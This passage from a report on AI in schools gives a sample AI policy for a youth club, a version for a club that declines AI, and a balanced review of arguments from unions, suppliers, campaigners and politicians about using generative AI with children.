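She also shows the draft to four members. Young people similarly help with the risk assessments for Essex Youth Service's video gaming clubs, according to the National Youth Agency. Harbour Club members might well ask whether they can use the chatbot for homework, which would lead to a rule about schoolwork in the policy.

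Ohio 4-H reviews its statement on AI every year or as needed, and JCamp 180 also suggests a yearly review. Software can change sooner than that, as Google Classroom did over a summer, so the trustees plan to review the policy after the two sessions, every September, and whenever a supplier changes its terms or adds a major feature.

### The policy that results

The policy fits on one side of paper, which gives the volunteers a fair chance of remembering it:

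1. We use AI at the club to learn how it works and where it goes wrong. Members write and draw their own projects.
2. The trustees approve each AI tool by name. Volunteers don't add others.
3. Only adults type, using the club's accounts. Members don't use AI on their own phones or accounts during sessions.
4. Nobody gives an AI tool a member's name, photograph, voice, school, health or family details. This includes leaders who are planning at home and anyone taking notes at a meeting.
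5. Two adults run every AI activity. One of them checks each answer or picture before members see it.
6. We tell parents a week ahead. Any member may choose another activity without giving a reason.
7. We don't use AI for members' schoolwork.
8. If we are worried about a child, we tell the safeguarding lead or the named trustee immediately, and we call 999 in an emergency. We report any other problem to the coordinator the same day.
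9. The trustees review this policy after the first two sessions, every September, and when a tool changes.

A club that wanted members aged 13 and over to have their own accounts would have to rewrite the third, fifth and sixth rules and collect parents' permission where the supplier asks for it. That is probably too much work for one paid coordinator to take on for two evenings of activity. An American club could use the same policy with its own emergency number, but its volunteers would also have to follow their state's rules on reporting abuse.

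### If the club decides against

The trustees might turn Tom down because he is the only volunteer who understands the tools, or because the members would rather finish the comic. That would be a good decision even if the trustees didn't think AI was harmful.

The club would still need a short policy, because members will go on using AI at home. The Raspberry Pi Foundation's *Helping young people stay safe online in the age of AI* notes that many young people use these tools independently, often without guidance, and it includes youth leaders and volunteers among the adults who should talk to them about trust and risk. It has produced animations, discussion questions and activities that need no computer. A version for a club that says no could read:

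1. Members and leaders don't use generative AI during sessions, on any device. If an AI summary appears in a web search, we skip it and open the websites instead.
2. A member who needs an AI tool because of a disability may use it. The coordinator agrees the details with the family.
3. Leaders may use AI at home to plan sessions if they check the results and enter nothing about members.
4. Once a term, we talk about AI or do an activity about it without using it.
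5. Members can tell us about anything that has happened to them with AI, such as an upsetting chat or a fake picture. They won't be in trouble for having used it. If we are worried about a child, we tell the safeguarding lead or the named trustee immediately.
6. The trustees review this policy every September.

The club has no filter and can't enforce the first rule on a phone with mobile data. If a volunteer finds a 13-year-old asking ChatGPT for a plot twist, the volunteer can only tell her to put the phone away. The volunteer could then ask the others at the table to suggest a twist.

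## The case for adoption and the case for caution

The Harbour Club's trustees could defend either of their policies, and few people outside the club would mind which they chose. School systems have to decide while companies, unions and parents lobby them, although few of these groups want schools to use AI everywhere or not at all.

### Who is arguing, and what they stand to gain

AI suppliers have a commercial interest in schools, which can bring them a whole generation of customers at once. Microsoft has launched a $4 billion programme of AI training, research and free tools, including Copilot for every school district in its home state of Washington, according to Fortune's *Why OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic are funding millions in teacher training* (2025).

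District technology leaders have to make any rule on AI work. Mote (2026), who runs the education nonprofit InnovateEDU, told a US Senate subcommittee that districts use an average of 2,982 digital tools in a school year. To enforce a ban, these leaders would have to check every tool for AI.

Governments want workers who can use AI, but they also want parents' votes. Youth workers depend on children choosing to turn up, so a chatbot that keeps a lonely child company at home competes with them. The best-known parents' groups want restrictions, but some are angrier about being left out of decisions. According to *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use* (Klein, 2026), Keri Rodrigues of the National Parents Union called New York's moratorium "a political mess" because parents heard about it after the fact.

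Children have the most at stake but are the least organised group. At New York's announcement, a state legislator said that pupils trying the pilot programs had told her they wanted to think critically and didn't want AI to give them answers (transcript, New York City Mayor's Office). She added that young people don't necessarily know the difference. Pupils at a mayor's press event are not a random sample.

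### What the teachers' unions want

Both national teachers' unions in the US have become warier of AI. When delegates of the larger union, the National Education Association, approved a policy statement on AI, the NEA (2024) described fair and safe use as essential to inspiring pupils. By July 2026, AI was one of the delegates' main worries, according to Sparks (2026) in *Teachers' Union Approves New Fund to Help Immigrant Teachers*.

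The American Federation of Teachers (AFT), with about 1.8 million members, works with AI companies while campaigning to restrict them. In 2025 it founded a training academy in a $23 million partnership with Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. In May 2026 its president, Randi Weingarten, called for a ban on student-facing AI in elementary schools and on companion chatbots for under-16s. Under her plan, older pupils would use AI only under a teacher's supervision. *Teachers' Union's AI Plan Seeks 'Big Tech Tax,' Elementary Screen Bans* (Sparks, 2026) quotes her as saying she wasn't calling for "a ban on AI or a bonfire of Chromebooks". *The American Federation of Teachers Has Outlined its Latest Priorities* (Sparks, 2026) reports that the union's delegates adopted the plan in July, including a tax on AI developers and AI protections in labour contracts.

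Some state unions go further. In December Jeff Freitas, president of the California Federation of Teachers, argued in CalMatters' *Why California teachers want a statewide pause on AI in classrooms* (2026) for a statewide moratorium. He wants it to last until a new law gives teachers a say and training, protects privacy and forbids schools to replace teachers with AI. His conditions do not include finding out whether pupils learn more or less with AI.

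The Massachusetts Teachers Association's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and EdTech Campaign Toolkit* supplies local branches with sample letters, contract clauses and resolutions for a moratorium on student-facing generative AI in every grade. The 117,000-member union argues that education is a human connection and that AI is the latest in a long line of gimmicks. In a worksheet included in the toolkit, one local branch lists the loss of union work among the dangers and demands a pause on all generative AI until the district has agreed contract language and policies for pupils.

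A union's self-interest is not enough reason to dismiss its call for a pause on AI in schools. A teacher who fears for her job may still be right that her pupils can't explain their own essays. But parents who support a union's campaign should ask whether it wants the pause to end when the union and the employer sign a contract or when there is evidence about AI's effects.

### "They use it anyway"

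Mote calls generative AI an "arrival technology" because teachers and children began using it on their own before schools could test it. She cites a survey in which 86% of students used it. If schools stay out, children will learn about AI from friends and from consumer chatbots that, in her view, are designed to please users and keep them coming back. A teacher can at least show them examples of wrong answers that sound confident.

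The best reply is that a teacher can do this without giving pupils accounts, as the Harbour Club did. The argument is a good one for lessons about AI, which only 27% of American teenagers remember having had, but a weaker one for putting a chatbot on every laptop.

Estonia's AI Leap programme offers an early test of guided use, because its pupils got a version of ChatGPT built to support reasoning. Brookings' *3 reasons why 'going slow to go fast' is the right approach* (2026) reports that in the first year teachers saved an average of 1.8 hours a week on administration. But 73.4% of them agreed that pupils could produce good work without being able to explain the reasoning, and many pupils said they now asked AI before a teacher. These are opinions rather than test scores, and some of that work may have come from ordinary chatbots on pupils' phones. The start is still disappointing, because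 Estonia did much of what advocates recommend.

### Richer and poorer children

Jean-Claude Brizard, chief executive of Digital Promise, a technology and equity nonprofit, called New York's moratorium a "knee-jerk reaction". He argued that children of middle- and upper-income parents will learn to use AI at home whatever the schools do, so the city's poorer children will suffer. His argument has some merit. Nearly half of the American 9- to 12-year-olds who use AI told Common Sense Media that they use it on a school device, and a child without her own device loses more when the school blocks AI.

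The campaign group Fairplay predicts the opposite. Its *Coalition of Organizations and Experts Calls for Pause on Generative AI* (2026) argues that poorer schools will have to rely on AI tutors while pupils at well-funded schools keep human teachers. A poor district that can't fill a maths post would be tempted to use an AI tutor instead.

Supporters and critics of AI in schools both cite anecdotes about wealthy families. Pat Garofalo, in American Economic Liberties Project's *Economic Liberties Urges Mamdani, NYC Public Schools to Place Moratorium*, claims that Silicon Valley parents keep their own children away from AI products. *Mamdani to New York City kids* (Gioino, 2026) reports that, a few miles from where Mamdani announced the moratorium, families pay close to $65,000 a year for Alpha School, which teaches academic subjects in two hours a day with AI tutoring software. Alpha claims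 that its pupils rank in the top 1% to 2% nationally, but it doesn't have to report results to the state. Its pupils spend the rest of the day in workshops with adults, which poorer schools would find harder to copy than the software.

Brizard's and Fairplay's predictions could both come true, with poorer children getting less practice with useful AI at home and more low-quality AI at school. A district that bans chatbots would need to teach children about AI some other way to address Brizard's concern, and one that buys AI tutors would need to keep its teachers to address Fairplay's.

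### Jobs, disability and a new language

Richard Culatta, head of the teacher-training organisation ISTE+ASCD, argues that pupils need digital tools to prepare for work. In Klein (2026), *Welcome to the 'Funky' Politics of the Tech in Schools Debate*, he says that without them children would get "an 18th-century education in a 21st-century world". More than 250 chief executives, including those of Microsoft and IBM, have signed a letter calling for computer science and AI education in every American high school.

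Brookings replies that children must learn to think before they use tools that do their thinking for them. An 11-year-old in 2026 won't start full-time work until the 2030s, long after today's chatbots have been replaced. The job-preparation argument is much stronger for a 17-year-old who is about to look for work. The executives' letter concerns high schools, so it doesn't contradict a ban up to grade 8.

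The case for AI is strongest for some children with disabilities and for children learning a new language. Janice Jackson, a former head of Chicago's schools, told Axios that technology has many benefits for these pupils and that "we shouldn't throw that out". Even if there are reasons for caution about long-term effects, a translation app can let a child who arrived last month follow a science lesson now.

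Fairplay answers that research on chatbots for language learners is promising in some areas and poor in others, and that children with conditions such as autism may come to depend on a chatbot instead of practising with people. That is a fair objection to using a chatbot to teach social skills, but it doesn't apply to eye-tracking software that lets a child write. New York, Frederick and Utah all exempt assistive technology, so in practice Jackson's side has largely won. But an exemption still usually depends on a formal plan. A child with undiagnosed dyslexia doesn't have one, and confident parents are better at getting one for their children.

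### Harm that takes years to show

In April 2026, 120 organisations and 142 experts signed Fairplay's statement calling for a five-year pause on student-facing generative AI, from pre-kindergarten to grade 12. They worry most that children will get less practice at thinking for themselves and dealing with people. These losses might not show up in this year's test results.

People who make this argument often cite phones as a precedent. Jabari Brisport, a New York state senator, said at the September announcement that the state had more than a decade of research when it restricted phones in schools, and that he was glad it wasn't waiting another decade to act on AI. *Please enact a two-year moratorium on the use of generative AI* (Haimson), the petition that helped start New York's campaign, says the phone ban came ten years too late.

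Supporters of adoption prefer to compare AI tools to calculators. The National (2026) reports that a high school teacher once complained that pupils were "addicted" to calculators, while educators and policymakers at the time stressed nuance over bans. Calculators turned out fairly well, partly because schools kept teaching arithmetic. But unlike calculators, AI tools can write the explanation as well as the answer, and can ask children how they are feeling. It is too early to know which comparison will prove wrong.

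Fairplay weakens a reasonable argument by overstating the evidence. Its statement includes a claim that pupils who study with chatbots do worse than those who study without them, even when the chatbot won't give answers. But in the Turkish trial, pupils whose chatbot gave only hints did about as well as those with textbooks. Jared Cooney Horvath, a neuroscientist who signed the statement, said that nearly every study of AI in schools reports something bad, but the results that the Stanford researchers collected are mixed.

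The best reply to the argument for a pause is that benefits can also be slow to appear, and a pause would hide them. A pause in schools also wouldn't stop children from using chatbots at home, so any slow harm from using them for homework would continue.

### Profit and early habits

Mamdani said in September that AI companies exist to make a profit whether they sell betting models or education tools. Josh Golin, Fairplay's director, says in its *Statement on AFT/UFT Deal with Microsoft* (2026) that AI companies hope pupils who use their products all day in class will keep using them at night, when there will probably be no protections. He cites no evidence, but free accounts for whole states make more commercial sense if some of the children become paying adults. Companies also help to shape the rules. BetaNYC reports that Google and OpenAI sat on the advisory council that informed New York's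 abandoned spring guidance.

Publishers also profit from textbooks, and a company's profit motive doesn't show that its product fails. Google and Eedi, for instance, published figures that left their AI's advantage over human tutors uncertain. A profit motive is a good reason to insist on outside evaluation and a strict contract, but not to ignore every result a company has paid for, as Mamdani seemed to do.

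Microsoft's agreement with the AFT in September, which the union calls "iron-clad", lets American school districts add legally enforceable terms to their Microsoft contracts. The terms bar Microsoft from training AI on pupils' data or offering pupils AI companions, and give schools notice of new features and control over them. Notice and control would have spared many schools their trouble with Google's Gemini tab.

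The deal has gaps, though. *Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI* (Sparks, 2026) reports that Microsoft may still improve its products with data on how pupils use the tools, once it has removed identifying details, and that researchers have found AI can often work out whose data it is. In September the union was still negotiating with Anthropic and OpenAI. Golin praised the protections but objected that schools would have to enforce them and that the deal doesn't address whether children should use these products at all. The AFT's New York affiliate also seems to think privacy protections aren't enough. Its president, Michael Mulgrew, helped to announce the deal but still supports the city's moratorium.

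### When school makes it compulsory

Parents have less control over AI in school assignments than over a child's phone. Fairplay's campaigners say that schools are forcing pupils to use AI, and that some parents who ask to opt out are refused or face retaliation. The concern is strongest for young children and sensitive data. Haimson complains in a petition that parents cannot find out how the reading program Amira uses recordings of their children's voices.

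Schools compel children to do most of what they do there, including reading novels they hate. That power is a reason to choose tools carefully, but a compulsory tool covered by a contract and used with a teacher in the room may be safer than one a child chooses to use in a bedroom. Opt-outs help, but they can create more work for teachers. In Vermont, the state teachers' union opposed a bill to let parents opt their children out of classroom technology, because teachers would have to prepare two versions of every assignment.

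The argument hardly applies to youth clubs, which children attend by choice.

### Who has to prove what

Emily Cherkin, a teacher who helped to write Fairplay's statement, compares classroom AI to an untested drug. In Fairplay's *Pause GenAI in PreK-12 Schools for 5 Years, Orgs and Experts Say* (2026), she says that no children's hospital would prescribe a drug just because it had the potential to save lives. On this view, schools should refuse an AI product until its supplier proves it safe and effective.

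However, schools have always chosen textbooks, timetables and homework policies without the trials that hospitals rely on, and a rule requiring trials would stop most of what schools do. One of Fairplay's five conditions for ending the pause is also impossible to meet. It requires products to "demonstrate absolute safety", which even ordinary school activities such as playground football couldn't do.

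Mote's alternative, by contrast, is too lenient. She wants every tool to meet at least the lowest of the four federal evidence levels before it enters a classroom. A report by her organisation and the education software company Instructure found that about 40% of tools made for education meet one of the levels, compared with 2% of consumer tools. But the lowest level doesn't require any proof that a tool works, so the makers of Pip, the flattering owl, could probably meet it easily.

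It seems sensible to ask for evidence in proportion to the risk. A pilot that the school can stop, in which 16-year-olds use a tool for 20 minutes a week, needs much less evidence than a program that will teach six-year-olds to read.

A pause would also make it harder to find out whether AI tools help children learn. Fairplay wants independent auditors to check products during the pause, but an audit can't measure learning unless some children use the product. Mote cites an early study from Duval County, Florida, by the research organisation WestEd, in which AI tutoring made second-graders 28 percentage points more likely to reach the expected standard in English. Older pupils gained nothing from the same amount of tutoring. Because the effect was so large in one grade and absent in the others, the study needs repeating before anyone relies on it, and a national pause would make that impossible.

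### What evidence could settle

Some of these disputes are about facts, and the right study could at least narrow them.

| Dispute | What could help to settle it |
|---|---|
| Do young children learn less if they practise with a chatbot? | A trial with eight-year-olds, tested without AI months later |
| Does using a product in class lead to more use at home? | Usage records from similar districts with and without it |
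| Do school bans leave poorer children behind? | The same AI literacy test for richer and poorer pupils, in places with and without bans |
| Do suppliers keep their privacy promises? | Independent audits |
| May a school go ahead when nobody knows the effects? | No study |
| Is time with a teacher worth more than its effect on scores? | No study |
| Should parents, teachers or voters have the last word? | No study |

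The last three are about values, though people often argue about them as if they were about facts. A good trial showing that an AI tutor raised eight-year-olds' maths scores would probably satisfy Mote but not the Massachusetts union, because the union thinks education is more than delivering information. The union also wants to keep AI out until "we fully understand its risks and dangers", and no study will ever provide that full understanding.

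Who bears the burden of proof matters most while evidence is limited. Two school board members could agree on every trial result so far and still vote differently, because one thinks it is worse to harm children with an unproven tool and the other thinks it is worse to withhold a useful one. They would do better to acknowledge this disagreement than to cite studies to each other.

### Positions in between

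The most cautious of the middle positions is to teach AI literacy without giving children accounts. This costs little, though children may learn less about a tool they never use. The Massachusetts union rejects even this and calls AI literacy a "Trojan Horse" for privatising schools. Its suspicion is easier to understand where a supplier pays for the lessons, as Microsoft did in Seattle. A school can avoid that problem by writing its own lessons.

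Another position would allow teachers, but not pupils, to use AI. This fits the finding that AI tutoring works best in support of a human tutor, and teachers could still save time, as they did in Estonia. Brookings supports a similar rule, with exceptions for assistive technology, translation and computing courses. It also admires projects in the Netherlands in which teachers choose a problem and design a tool for it with researchers. The weak point is the quality of teaching materials, since pupils of the Turkish teachers who barely edited their AI-generated materials became less motivated.

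New York compromised by allowing AI tools only in high school. This fits the argument about jobs, and older pupils are better able to judge an answer. But Martina Meijer, a New York teacher who campaigned for the moratorium, told Mills Rodrigo that teenagers are "extremely vulnerable" because they are the ones having mental health crises and using chatbots as free therapy. The clearest evidence of lost learning also comes from teenagers, so a high-school-only rule needs time limits and supervision like New York's.

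Many districts loosen their AI rules as pupils get older. According to Tech Policy Press' *Across the US, School Districts Wrestle with Classroom AI Policy*, a typical policy allows only monitored use up to sixth grade, then lets pupils use approved tools without direct supervision. This compromise is easy to explain to parents, but it can easily go wrong if nobody checks how pupils use the tools after sixth grade.

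### Allies across party lines

These positions do not follow party lines. Mamdani, a democratic socialist, and Utah's Republican legislature restricted classroom AI in the same year. The First Lady has promoted the idea of a robot teacher called Plato, while the Surgeon General's office in the same administration advised less screen time. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator and usually an ally of President Trump, blames classroom screens for worse mental health and worse results. The Biden administration encouraged schools to explore AI but warned about relying on it for important decisions.

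Teachers' unions are divided in the same way. In Iowa, the state teachers' union backed a bill to limit digital lessons in elementary schools to 60 minutes a day. The bill's sponsor was a Republican who helped found a local chapter of Moms for Liberty, a conservative parents' group. In Kansas, the National Education Association's affiliate joined school districts and the state parent-teacher association in opposing a Republican's bill to ban most technology from elementary schools.

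Angela Arsenault, a Democrat who also signed Fairplay's statement, sponsored the opt-out bill that Vermont's teachers' union opposed. She and Republican sponsors of similar bills in Kansas and Tennessee have all drawn on Horvath's book *The Digital Delusion*, which blames classroom technology for falling achievement.
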